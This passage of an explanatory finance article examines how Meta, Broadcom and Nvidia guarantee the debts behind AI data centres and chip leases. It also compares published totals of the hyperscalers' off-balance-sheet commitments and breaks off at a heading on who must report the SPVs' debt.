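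Van Nieuwerburgh compares the guarantee to a bundle of put options. A put option gives its owner the right to sell something at a fixed price, which is valuable when the market price has fallen below it. In effect, the venture can make Meta pay the difference between the threshold and a lower market value. Unlike the owner of an ordinary put option, though, the venture can't choose when to use the guarantee and has to wait until Meta leaves.

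Meta therefore kept much of the risk that the campus would lose value, and gave up 80% of any gain. It also took on the risk of construction delays and cost overruns, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's slides. The guarantee replaced most of what lenders would normally get from a long lease.

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars in extra interest on this deal to protect its share price. Investors value Meta more like a software company than a builder of infrastructure, and keeping debt and property off its balance sheet helps preserve that view. Meta's shares were worth about $1.64 trillion in February 2026, so the deal would have covered its extra interest if it kept them from falling by even 0.4%. That is plausible, but Van Nieuwerburgh does not measure whether the deal supported the share price.

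A columnist argued in IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) that Meta did not appear to have so much debt that it needed to keep more off its books, and that it had paid extra for a structure that drew a lot of unwanted attention. That criticism seemed strong in February but is weaker now that Meta is spending so much more. On 31 October, IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reported S&P's forecast that Meta's capital spending would exceed $225 billion in 2027, up from $140 billion in 2026.

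On 28 July 2026 Meta (2026) announced a similar venture with BlackRock for a data centre in El Paso, Texas, which should begin operating in 2028. BlackRock's funds would own 80%, and the campus would cost about $14 billion. An SPV called Sopaipilla raised about $12.5 billion in debt. Meta again chose four-year leases that it could extend to 20 years, and gave guarantees for the first 16. The guarantees' threshold starts at about $13 billion, again slightly above the debt.

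### When the guarantor is also the tenant

At Hyperion, Meta both pays the rent and guarantees the property's value. The guarantee protects lenders if Meta chooses to leave while it is still able to pay. It protects them much less if Meta becomes insolvent, because Meta would stop paying rent and might also be unable to honour the guarantee.

Hyperion's lenders therefore depend on Meta's long-term finances, even though they lent to a separate company. S&P's recent decisions reflect that link. In late October 2026 it kept Meta's rating at AA- but changed the outlook to negative, meaning a downgrade is possible within two years. According to Schmedders, S&P also changed the outlook on the SPVs behind Hyperion and El Paso. The two campuses are in different states and have different owners, but both depend on Meta, so lending to both spreads risk less than it might seem.

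A supplier's guarantee, such as Broadcom's on the chips that Anthropic leases, lets lenders claim payment from a second company. If Anthropic defaults, the guaranteed lenders lose money only if Broadcom also fails to pay or the shortfall exceeds the guarantee's limit.

The second company's backing is less reassuring if both companies depend on the same industry. Stefan Hepp, who teaches at Chicago Booth, argued in the school's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* that Broadcom's guarantee is weakest in the conditions that would trigger it. A collapse in demand for AI could make Anthropic default, push down the price of used chips and cut Broadcom's sales at the same time. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it might still be able to pay if AI disappointed.

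Broadcom takes the risk to sell more chips, while Meta does so to get a data centre on short leases. Meta also has some control over whether it ever has to pay, whereas Broadcom can't ensure that Anthropic keeps paying. If the campus has lost value by 2033, Meta can renew the leases, keep paying rent and wait for the threshold to fall.

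## Guarantees on leased chips: Broadcom and Nvidia

Unlike Meta, Broadcom and Nvidia have given guarantees on behalf of their customers, chiefly Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT.

### Why a chip seller would back its customers' debts

Anthropic and OpenAI need far more computing power than they can pay for in advance, and lenders have only a short history to judge them by. Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence*, the company's public defence of its guarantees, describes such customers as growing faster than their balance sheets can support. They may have plenty of revenue but lack the investment-grade credit that lenders want before financing a site that will take decades to pay off.

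A large chipmaker has that credit. If it promises to cover lenders' losses, the lenders accept a lower interest rate, so the customer pays less rent and can afford more chips. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, called Nvidia's offer "in a certain sense, a price cut" (Roytburg, 2026, *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded*). Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye made the same point to Brush and colleagues, and added that demand for chips would now depend more on credit market conditions.

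Unlike a price cut, which lowers the seller's revenue on every chip, a guarantee costs nothing while the customer keeps paying, though it may cost a lot if the customer stops. Chipmakers can afford to take that risk because their products are so profitable. In the quarter to April 2026, Nvidia kept 74.9% of its revenue after direct production costs, according to the investment platform INDmoney.

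Suppose Nvidia sells $10 billion of chips to a customer that could not have borrowed the money without a guarantee from Nvidia. The chips cost about $2.5 billion to make, so Nvidia earns $7.5 billion. If the customer later defaults and the guarantee costs Nvidia $4 billion, Nvidia is still $3.5 billion better off than without the sale. But if the customer would have found the money anyway, Nvidia has lost $4 billion without gaining a sale. This calculation also assumes that outside lenders paid for the chips. If Nvidia had lent the money itself, it would still be owed much of the $10 billion.

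Competition is another motive for Nvidia. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have plenty of money and are developing their own chips, which could eventually threaten Nvidia's sales. CJ Muse, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, told Axios that Nvidia saw cheap finance as another way to keep customers using its chips rather than its competitors'. Broadcom helps design many of those rival chips, and by June it had its own financing scheme.

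### Broadcom's deal for Anthropic

Broadcom calls its scheme the AI XPV Platform. In its *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said it aimed to bring its technology together with the investors that have the strongest balance sheets. 李's *博通联手阿波罗、黑石打造350亿美元AI融资平台，Anthropic成首个大客户* reports that the platform should finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2028. Companies measure large data centres by the electricity they use, and a gigawatt is about the output of a big nuclear reactor.

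The first deal, also called Big Sky, pays for a little more than one gigawatt of computing capacity for Anthropic. An SPV buys tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Broadcom develops with Google, and leases them to Anthropic. Apollo led the financing, and Blackstone joined. Wallstreetcn relayed Bloomberg's account of the terms on 6 June.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Buyers | Broadcom's support |
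|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 senior notes | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US government bonds | Banks | Yes |
| A2 senior notes | $24 billion | 5.75% | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene | Yes |
| B junior notes | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | Not stated | No |
| Equity | $0.8 billion | None | Atlas SP Partners, part of Apollo | No |

The debt totals $34.5 billion, which most reports round to $35 billion. Atlas effectively owns the SPV, although it put in only about 2% of the money. The junior notes and the equity together make up 15% of the total, so at the outset the chips could lose about 15% of their value before they were worth less than the senior notes they back.

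李, citing the Financial Times, reported that the junior debt cost about twice as much as the senior debt, but the stated rates of 8.5% for the junior debt and 5.75% for the senior debt differ by a factor of about one and a half. 李 also reported that the junior notes sold for 98 to 99 cents on the dollar, which would raise their return slightly, while Wallstreetcn reported that they sold at full price.

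The guarantee made the deal much cheaper. If the A2 notes had paid the junior rate of 8.5%, the interest would have come to about $2 billion more over five years, assuming equal yearly repayments. That probably overstates the saving, because senior lenders are repaid first even without a guarantee and would have accepted a lower rate. Without the guarantee, they might also have lent less.

Broadcom pays only if Anthropic fails to pay rent for a set period and the chips then sell for less than the SPV owes on the senior notes. It would cover the whole shortfall for the A1 and A2 investors, but none of the losses on the junior notes.

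### The $29 billion limit

On 8 June, Broadcom arranged for an "investor partner" to take on agreements to buy racks of AI chips and lease them to a customer. Broadcom backed the customer's lease payments over five-year terms, with a maximum exposure of $29 billion. Broadcom (2026) disclosed this limit in its report for the quarter to 3 May, in a note on events after the quarter ended.

That is slightly less than the $30 billion of senior notes, probably because the racks arrive in stages. Broadcom's exposure grows as the SPV installs racks and shrinks as Anthropic pays rent. Anthropic will have made some payments before the last racks are running, so the exposure never reaches the full amount.

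Broadcom describes its promise slightly differently from the press reports, as covering the customer's rent rather than the chips' resale value. After a default, according to the note, Broadcom can either arrange a sale of the racks and pay the shortfall, or take over the lease, pay the rent itself and look for another customer to use the chips. Taking over the lease would be useful if many used chips were for sale at once and prices were temporarily low. It would be expensive if prices never recovered, since Broadcom would have paid rent for chips that kept losing value.

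The $29 billion maximum is large but manageable for a company of Broadcom's size. Broadcom (2026) reported $14.2 billion of cash from operations for the quarter to 2 August, so the maximum is about two quarters' worth. It is also 43% of the $66.7 billion that Broadcom owed on its own debt in May. Bondholders could probably accept one such deal, but in August they were worried about how many more would follow.

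### Forecasts of Broadcom's future guarantees

Bank of America estimated in August that the platform could carry $370 billion of senior debt by mid-2029. Barclays estimated that Broadcom's cumulative guarantees would reach $739 billion by 2028.

Barclays added up all the guarantees that Broadcom would give over the period, while Bank of America appears to have estimated how much debt would be outstanding on a particular date. A cumulative total like Barclays's includes debts that the borrower has since repaid.

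But repayments explain only part of the $369 billion gap between the two forecasts. If the platform raised $739 billion evenly over three years and repaid each loan evenly over five, it would have repaid about $222 billion by the end of the third year and would still owe about $517 billion. The rest of the gap must come from other assumptions, such as how many data centres Broadcom's customers build, what the chips cost and how much of the debt Broadcom supports.

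The June deal is a rough check on both numbers. It raised about $35 billion for a little over one gigawatt, so 20 gigawatts would cost somewhat less than $700 billion at the same price. To reach $739 billion of guarantees, Broadcom would have to complete the whole programme on time and guarantee nearly all of its financing. Bank of America's forecast allows for delays, cheaper chips and customers that can borrow without a guarantee.

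Broadcom soon planned another financing, of about $100 billion. In August, it was seeking $60 billion or more of debt for Anthropic and other customers, and Apollo and Blackstone were again in the talks, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips*. In late October, Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley agreed to provide $63 billion to buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment for Anthropic, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*.

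The October deal was much smaller than $100 billion but matched the amount of debt under discussion in August. It was nearly twice the size of the June deal, and Bank of America was now one of the lenders. The bank's analyst had lowered the recommendation on Broadcom's bonds in August because of the financing platform. Banks keep research and lending separate, so the two decisions don't necessarily conflict. Loans to the SPV are also backed by the chips and the rent, unlike Broadcom's ordinary bonds.

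The two deals raised about $98 billion in less than five months. If Broadcom supported the same share of the October deal as of the June deal, its maximum exposure would rise by about $52 billion, to roughly $81 billion. This is only an illustration, because earlier reports suggested that Broadcom might guarantee just part of the new debt. Its annual report, which was not yet due in early December, should give the actual limit.

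### Nvidia's $500 billion plan

Nvidia's plan of 10 August resembles Broadcom's platform but involves more investment firms and has fewer details so far. Each of the six firms would look for suitable projects and submit requests to Nvidia, according to Axios' *Nvidia's AI revolution will be securitized*. Some would invest through their insurance businesses and others through credit funds.

In its results later in August, Nvidia still described the partnerships as subject to definitive agreements. It expected them to raise the $500 billion "over time" and gave no deadline.

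Reports gave different impressions of what Huang meant by support for "up to 25% of an opportunity". Brush and colleagues called it financing support, which could suggest that Nvidia would provide a quarter of the money. Roytburg described it as protection against a fall in the chips' value. INDmoney cited a Barron's report that the limit was 25% of an individual transaction, and noted that Nvidia's press release of 10 August did not mention the percentage.

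Axios quoted Nvidia as saying that it "may provide a residual-value support mechanism for up to 25% of an opportunity" and will assess each project separately. The 25% is therefore a limit on a guarantee of the assets' value, and it applies to each project individually. Nvidia has not offered to lend a quarter of the money. Its guarantees would reach $125 billion, a quarter of the $500 billion, only if the firms raised the full sum and Nvidia gave the maximum support to every project.

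It is unclear what "an opportunity" includes. If a project costs $12 billion and borrows $10 billion, a quarter of the cost is $3 billion and a quarter of the debt is $2.5 billion. Nvidia might also have meant a quarter of any loss, which would be $1 billion if the lenders were $4 billion short. The project's total cost is the most natural reading and the closest to Barron's description, but only the final agreements can confirm it.

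Even on that reading, lenders would get less protection than Broadcom gave. In the earlier example of a $12 billion chip purchase, a default after one year left the senior lenders $3.2 billion short if the chips sold for 40% of their cost, and $6.2 billion short if they sold for 15%. A guarantee capped at $3 billion would cover almost all of the first loss but less than half of the second, while Broadcom's promise to the A1 and A2 investors would cover either loss in full.

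Nvidia presents this as a strength, because investors who stand to lose money have a reason to check whether the customer can pay. Joseph Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, agreed that the plan eased worries about circular financing, in which a supplier helps to fund purchases of its own products. Analysts at UBS Global Wealth Management thought it raised more questions about circular financing, Axios reported. How carefully lenders check customers will depend largely on how often Nvidia offers support. If they will finance only the projects it backs, they will be relying more on Nvidia's ability to pay than on the customer's.

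### OpenAI's campus in Ohio

Nvidia's largest guarantee is separate from the $500 billion plan. It covers land, power supply and buildings, which Nvidia calls "land, power and shell", but no chips. The guarantee is for a data-centre campus in Pike County, Ohio, on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant.

SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the campus, and OpenAI will lease it for 20 years. Nvidia (2026) announced the arrangement on 17 August and said it would also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The developers plan at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation, enough to run about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment. Nvidia's guarantee covers the first 4.25 gigawatts, and Nvidia has an option to support the rest.

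When the talks became public in July, Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) reported that Nvidia was involved because the developer could borrow on better terms if Nvidia backed its tenant, OpenAI.

#### From $250 billion to $105 billion

In July, Nvidia was in talks to guarantee as much as $250 billion. On 14 August, the Wall Street Journal reported that the figure had fallen below $120 billion after investors objected to the risk, according to State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026). Three days later, Nvidia disclosed that the signed agreements limit the guarantee to $105 billion.

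In *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, Hong (2026) compared the final limit with the July figure. The reduction is less dramatic than it looks because the Journal's August report described a guarantee for the first phase only. The signed deal works out to about $24.7 billion per gigawatt. If Nvidia exercised its option on the remaining 3.75 gigawatts at the same rate, it would add about $93 billion, for a total of $198 billion. Assuming the July figure was for the whole campus, nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from postponing a decision about the remaining capacity.

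Nvidia does not have to use the option, so the smaller number is the right measure of what it owes now. Bondholders still have reason to watch the extra exposure, because Nvidia can take it on "in our sole discretion", according to its report for the quarter to 26 July (Nvidia, 2026).

#### How Nvidia could have to pay

SB Energy will build the first 4.25 gigawatts in nine phases, and Nvidia's guarantee for each phase generally begins when OpenAI's lease on it does. Nvidia expects the first guarantee to begin in its 2029 financial year, which starts in early 2028. It should therefore have nothing to pay before then, even if OpenAI ran into financial trouble in 2027. The amount at risk will rise as SB Energy completes more phases, and fall over each 20-year lease as OpenAI pays its rent.

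OpenAI triggers the guarantee if it fails to pay under a lease, or becomes insolvent and defaults as a result. Nvidia can then take over the lease, look for a new tenant, start a sale or let the lease end. It can also put off the decision for up to a year while paying certain project costs, INDmoney reported. If a new tenant or buyer leaves the owner with less than a guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays the difference, up to the overall limit of $105 billion.

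The Next Web's *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings* argues that the final agreement protects the value of the property, not what OpenAI owes. The distinction is real but easy to overstate. Nvidia itself described the guarantee as covering defined portions of lease and power payments, along with a residual-value commitment. A data centre is also worth roughly what somebody will pay to use it. Nvidia would owe little or nothing if another company took over at the same rent, but if nobody wanted the campus, it would owe the guaranteed minimum, which OpenAI's rent would otherwise have covered.

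That minimum in each year matters more than the $105 billion limit for estimating a likely loss. State of AI noted that Nvidia's first disclosure did not include a schedule. Nvidia later filed a guarantee agreement with its quarterly report. According to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap*, the agreement covers the costs of the data centre, its power supply and its transmission links. Some of those costs, such as that of a power line to the campus in southern Ohio, would be hard to recover from anyone else if the campus were empty.

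Nvidia has some protection because OpenAI has promised to repay anything that Nvidia pays out. State of AI pointed out that this promise is weak because Nvidia would need the money just after OpenAI had failed to pay its rent. The claim would still have some value, since an insolvent company may have assets to divide among its creditors. Nvidia's chances might also be better if OpenAI had missed payments because of a temporary shortage of cash. But Nvidia could hardly count on recovering the full amount.

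The guarantee also ends early if OpenAI achieves a satisfactory credit rating. State of AI aptly compared it to a substitute credit rating, because lenders rely on Nvidia's credit until OpenAI's own is good enough. Nvidia might be free of the obligation long before the 20 years are up, but if OpenAI struggles, the guarantee will last as long as the leases.

#### What Nvidia gets in return

In exchange, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* noted that this shuts Broadcom and the rival chipmaker AMD out of OpenAI's largest planned campus. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems at the site could bring in $150 billion to $200 billion of revenue. OpenAI could replace the systems several times over the life of the buildings.

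At Nvidia's recent profit margin, one generation of chips would leave it about $112 billion to $150 billion after direct costs, more than the most it could lose on the guarantee. But this comparison overstates the deal's benefit to Nvidia, because OpenAI would probably have bought many of those chips anyway and put them somewhere else. Brush and colleagues reported that Nvidia was also discussing whether to finance $350 billion of OpenAI's chip purchases for the project. If Nvidia lent OpenAI the money for the chips and guaranteed the buildings that house them, a default could cause it losses on both the loan and the guarantee.

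Nvidia says the financing is not circular because OpenAI will pay the rent. Nvidia is indeed not giving OpenAI money to hand back for chips. But SB Energy can borrow cheaply because of Nvidia's guarantee, and the campus it builds will use Nvidia's products, so some of the demand for those products depends on Nvidia's own credit.

Nvidia's stronger argument is that it could find another tenant if OpenAI left, because many companies use its chips and write software for them. The scarcity of good sites with a power connection supports this. Land and power were a growing obstacle for data centres because of an ageing grid and local opposition, according to a Reuters report carried on a Euronext page. However, State of AI observed that no purpose-built AI campus of several gigawatts had ever needed a new tenant. There is no past deal from which to estimate the rent, and Nvidia would be looking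 for a replacement just after one of the world's largest buyers of computing power had failed to pay.

### Nvidia's other promises to customers

Six days before the Ohio announcement, Moore described Nvidia's direct credit risk as mostly limited to support for a couple of smaller cloud companies. The maximum on those guarantees was $3.5 billion. With the Ohio deal, Nvidia put the total at $108.5 billion, 31 times as much. INDmoney calculated that paying the full $105 billion added by the deal would take about two quarters of operating cash flow at the rate Nvidia earned early in 2026. Relative to company income, the Ohio guarantee is therefore about as large as Broadcom's June guarantee.

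The total leaves out two other kinds of support that Nvidia disclosed in the same quarterly report. One is a promise to rent $36 billion of computing capacity from cloud companies that buy its chips. If those companies find a better price, they can sell the capacity to other customers instead, which reduces Nvidia's commitment. For the cloud companies' lenders, the promise works much like a guarantee, because Nvidia pays for the capacity even if other customers are scarce.

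Nvidia has also signed about $20 billion of data-centre leases that it expects to pass on to other companies. The leases run for around 15 years and should begin in its 2028 and 2029 financial years. If Nvidia can't find anyone to take them over, it will owe the rent.

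## What the $70 billion counts and what it leaves out

Bloomberg called the guarantees "shadow credit backstops" in its headline on the $70 billion, as listed in PULSE's *AI Is Driving Up Treasury Yields* (2026). Meta and Broadcom gave the guarantees between October 2025 and July 2026, before Nvidia announced its financing plan.

### Three guarantees at their limits

Al Bayan relayed Bloomberg's figures for three deals: about $28 billion for Beignet, the SPV behind Meta's Louisiana campus; about $13 billion for Sopaipilla, the SPV behind its Texas campus; and about $29 billion for Big Sky, Broadcom's chip deal for Anthropic. Al Bayan did not give a total, but the figures add up to $70 billion. Al Bayan described them as the sizes of the deals, though they match the limits of the guarantees better than the amounts borrowed.

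| Deal | Guarantor | Debt raised | Most the guarantor could pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beignet | Meta | $27.3 billion | About $28 billion |
| Sopaipilla | Meta | About $12.5 billion | About $13 billion |
| Big Sky | Broadcom | $34.5 billion | $29 billion |
| Total | | About $74 billion | About $70 billion |

The $70 billion is therefore a maximum. Meta and Broadcom would owe all of it only if Meta left both campuses, Anthropic stopped paying, and the buildings and chips all proved worthless while each guarantee was at its peak.

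The three guarantees probably won't peak at the same time. Meta's cover campuses that should open in 2028 and 2029, when Broadcom's exposure should already be shrinking. If Anthropic has paid two years' rent by 2029, Broadcom's maximum will be roughly $17 billion, and the three guarantees will total at most about $58 billion.

The expected loss would be far smaller than the $70 billion maximum, because it takes into account how likely the guarantors are to have to pay and how much they would then owe. For example, if we assume a 5% chance that they have to pay and that they would then owe half the maximum, both made-up figures, the expected loss would be $1.75 billion.

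A small expected loss may not reassure bondholders, who earn a fixed rate of interest and have little to gain if the guarantees cost nothing. Brian Gelfand, who helps run global credit at the fund manager TCW, reportedly thought the risk of a rare but severe loss was somewhat high.

### Guarantees missing from the $70 billion

The $70 billion includes none of Alphabet's guarantees, which were larger than either Meta's or Broadcom's. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, searched the filings of the five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia for the period ending closest to 30 June. The newsletter found guarantees of up to $115 billion in total, including up to $51.4 billion from Alphabet and $3.3 billion from Oracle.

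About $43.8 billion of Alphabet's total is what the company calls "credit backstops" for separate data-centre entities. Bloomberg may have left these out because it counted only residual value guarantees, whereas a credit backstop can cover other things, such as a tenant's rent. The difference matters little to Alphabet's bondholders, since either promise could require the company to pay somebody else's lenders.

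Two days after Bloomberg's report, Nvidia disclosed its guarantee of up to $105 billion for the Ohio campus. Cape Fear Advisors put the total at $220 billion, including that guarantee, but its count ended before Meta's $13 billion Texas deal. Adding that deal brings the total to about $233 billion, more than three times the $70 billion that had worried investors.

Broadcom may since have added to the $70 billion if it supported the second big financing for Anthropic. *Wall Street's New $63 Billion AI Deal Reveals a Risk* (Duprey, 2026) dates that financing to 26 October.

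### Rent on data centres that have not opened

Hyperscalers often sign leases years before a data centre is ready. The future rent goes onto the company's balance sheet only when the lease begins, usually when the company can start using the building. Until then, the company describes the commitment in the notes to its accounts.

Moody's counted $662 billion of these leases at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026). That was 113% of the companies' debt as Moody's measures it. Leases that had already begun added about $307 billion in future rent.

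The total for leases that have not begun has grown quickly. Morgan Stanley put it at about $822 billion in a June report described in GMT8 Press' *The taste of an AI version of the subprime mortgage crisis*. By the middle of the year, it was $1.14 trillion for the seven companies that Cape Fear Advisors examined. Those seven include Broadcom and Nvidia, but they probably explain little of the increase because neither rents data centres on anything like the hyperscalers' scale.

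Three companies account for about three-quarters of the $1.14 trillion. Microsoft had $329 billion, Meta $279 billion and Oracle $260 billion, according to Global Macro Monitor's *The $2.5 T IOU*, which summarised a July column by Chris Bryant of Bloomberg Opinion.

A tenant might reduce its bill by renegotiating the rent or finding another company to take over the space. Both would be difficult if demand for AI had fallen and other tenants were trying to do the same.

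These totals are undiscounted, so a dollar of rent due in 15 years counts the same as a dollar due tomorrow. This makes leases look larger than equivalent debt. Suppose a company agrees to pay $100 million a year in rent for 15 years. The undiscounted total is $1.5 billion. If the company had instead borrowed $971 million at 6% and repaid it in equal annual instalments over 15 years, it would also have paid $100 million a year, but its accounts would have shown a debt of $971 million at the start.

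The totals understate what the companies will spend on equipment. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that computing equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI training campus, and the property and its power supply the other third. A company that rents an empty data centre will therefore probably have to spend about twice the building's cost to equip it. Some of that spending is already in its chip orders, but the rest is in neither total.

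Shorter leases also reduce the lease total without removing the risk. Meta signed a four-year lease in Louisiana instead of a 20-year one, which cut the future rent it had to disclose by about $50 billion, but it had to give the $28 billion guarantee in exchange.

### Orders for chips, memory and electricity

A purchase commitment is an agreement to buy something that the supplier has not yet delivered. Many are take-or-pay contracts, which require the buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it doesn't need it all. The buyer normally doesn't record a liability until delivery.

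Morgan Stanley's June report put the purchase commitments of the hyperscalers and Nvidia at about $982 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' later count, which also covers Broadcom, came to $1.93 trillion. Alphabet alone may explain half of the difference. Its commitments rose by $475 billion in one quarter, reaching $811 billion by midyear, according to Global Macro Monitor. Not all of that is for AI, because Alphabet also includes contracts for content.

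It is hard to know how much of this spending the companies could avoid. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, both said in July that they could slow their chip purchases if demand weakened. That would reduce spending a great deal, because equipment makes up so much of a campus's cost. But executives spending at this pace have a reason to sound flexible.

Memory contracts are harder to get out of. The memory-chip maker Micron has signed customers to agreements of about five years that cover at least $100 billion of its future revenue. Samsung may commit up to 70% of its capacity to long contracts with deposits and guarantees that make it expensive to leave. Meta has set aside nearly $11 billion of cash as security for infrastructure purchases through 2030. Bryant concluded from examples like these that the hyperscalers have much less freedom to cut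 spending than investors assume.

A supplier takes on more of the risk when its customers can delay orders. According to GMT8 Press, Nvidia's inventory and orders with suppliers had reached about 32% of the revenue analysts expected for its 2027 financial year, compared with 15% to 20% in the past. If the hyperscalers slowed their purchases, Nvidia could be left with parts it had already promised to buy.

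A purchase commitment also brings the buyer an asset, so the buyer's loss can be smaller than the payment. If a company paid $10 billion for chips that arrived during a slump, and could use or sell only $4 billion worth of them, it would lose $6 billion.

Some deals are hard to classify as either a purchase or a guarantee. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to a $6.3 billion deal to buy any data-centre capacity that the cloud company CoreWeave could not sell through early 2032. Nvidia would receive computing capacity for its money, but only capacity that other customers did not want. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* describes the deal as a way to make Nvidia's chips acceptable to lenders as collateral.

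### Why adding the promises together misleads

GMT8 Press wrongly lists about $110 billion of unpaid bills for equipment and construction as another off-balance-sheet exposure. These bills are accounts payable, which companies record as liabilities on their balance sheets. But analysts usually don't count them as debt, and the companies have been taking longer to pay, in effect borrowing from their suppliers. Oracle's average payment time rose by 370% in a year, Meta's by 73% and Microsoft's by 69%.

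Suppose one company has an unpaid bill, a lease, an order for chips and a guarantee, each for $10 billion. The table shows what the company would pay in good times and bad.

| Promise | If AI demand holds up | If AI demand collapses | What the company gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarantee of a customer's debt | Nothing | Up to $10 billion | Extra sales |
| 15-year lease that has not begun | $10 billion over 15 years | $10 billion, less any income from subletting | Use of a data centre |
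| Order for chips | $10 billion on delivery | $10 billion, or less if the supplier allows a delay | Chips, which may have lost value |
| Unpaid construction bill | $10 billion within months | $10 billion within months | Work that the builder has already done |

The $40 billion total would overstate the company's risk whether or not demand held up. If demand held up, the company would pay $30 billion and get a useful data centre and chips in return. If demand collapsed, it might pay the full $40 billion, but the building and chips would still be worth something. The rent would also be spread over 15 years, so at a 6% interest rate it would be equivalent to only about $6.5 billion of debt.

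Adding up several companies' promises can also count the same activity more than once. If Meta orders $10 billion of chips from Nvidia, and Nvidia orders $2.5 billion of parts to make them, the two companies have $12.5 billion of purchase commitments for $10 billion of chips.

Adding the promises to other AI totals can also count the same money twice. Chips that Meta has ordered for 2027 are in both its purchase commitments and forecasts of its capital spending for that year. The $70 billion of guarantees also overlaps with some counts of AI borrowing, which can include the SPVs' own debt. If an SPV borrows $10 billion and Broadcom guarantees all of it, adding the guarantee to the debt gives $20 billion, although lenders have lent only $10 billion.

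### Totals from $1 trillion to $4 trillion

Despite these problems, many organisations have published combined totals. One of the lowest comes from the insurer Allianz, whose *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* found more than $1 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments at eight companies, mostly leases that had not begun and long-term contracts for computing or power. In July the Japanese newspaper Nikkei put the major hyperscalers' "hidden debts" at about $1.65 trillion, according to Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* (2026).

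The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives the highest total, just over $4 trillion in potential exposure for the hyperscalers. The Bank counted SpaceX as a hyperscaler alongside the usual five, according to Faisal (2026) in *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*.

| Count | Companies | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
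| Allianz, mid-2026 | Five hyperscalers, Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX | Mostly leases not begun and long-term computing or power contracts | Over $1 trillion |
| Nikkei, July | Major hyperscalers | Off-balance-sheet obligations | About $1.65 trillion |
| Morgan Stanley, June | Hyperscalers and Nvidia | Purchase commitments and leases not begun | About $1.8 trillion |
| Bryant, July | Major hyperscalers | Leases not begun and contracted purchases | Over $2.5 trillion |
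| Bloomberg, October | Five hyperscalers | Data centres, equipment, energy, leases and some unrelated items | Over $3 trillion |
| Federal Reserve, mid-2026 | Five hyperscalers, Broadcom and Nvidia | Leases not begun, take-or-pay contracts and guarantees | Over $3 trillion |
| Bank of England, November | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | Existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities | Just over $4 trillion |

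Allianz counted the most companies but reached the lowest total, probably because it left out most orders for chips and memory. Bloomberg's October count, which The Next Web reported, covers future spending, including leases of up to 30 years. It is higher than Bryant's at least partly because the companies kept signing contracts, though the two counts may not cover exactly the same things.

The Bank of England's total includes debt that the companies have already issued, as EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explained, so it is not evidence of another $1 trillion of hidden commitments. The Federal Reserve counted debt separately and put it above $800 billion for the seven companies it covered. Adding that to the $3 trillion it counted in other commitments gives at least $3.8 trillion, close to the Bank of England's figure.

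The two central banks' totals match partly by coincidence, because the banks counted different companies. In Cape Fear Advisors' reconstruction of the Federal Reserve's total, roughly $310 billion comes from Nvidia's supply contracts and the guarantees from Nvidia and Broadcom. The Bank of England left out both companies but added SpaceX. It may also have included leases that had already begun, which would add several hundred billion dollars.

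Both central banks qualified their totals. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr called the $3 trillion a "potential maximum nominal value", and the Federal Reserve warned that its undiscounted figures were "not directly comparable" with debt, according to Lichtenberg. EconoTimes noted that the Bank of England was measuring potential exposure, not losses.

Guarantees were only about 4% of the $3.18 trillion that Cape Fear Advisors found, or about 7% with Nvidia's Ohio deal included. Bond investors still had good reason to single them out in August. A hyperscaler that pays rent gets a data centre to use, but a guarantor has to pay when a customer's project has failed, and what it gets in return may by then be worth very little.

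The larger commitments could still strain the companies' finances. They total $3 trillion, nearly four times the capital spending analysts expected from the hyperscalers in 2026, although the payments are spread over many years. Morgan Stanley saw no imminent threat to the companies' solvency and was more concerned that their spending was running ahead of their income from AI. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reported a Bank of England warning that the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of that income. A hyperscaler in that position would have less cash coming in to pay for leases and orders it had signed when it expected faster growth, and might have to borrow more just as lenders grew cautious.

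## How accountants and rating agencies treat the guarantees

Meta and Broadcom can promise lenders billions of dollars and still report little or no extra debt, because US accounting rules count such a promise as a liability only in certain circumstances. Rating agencies don't have to follow those rules, and S&P adds Broadcom's guarantee to the company's debt.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the accounting rules for US companies, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces them for companies that sell securities to the public. The relevant rules cover control of an SPV, leases and guarantees.

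### Who has to report the SPV's debt

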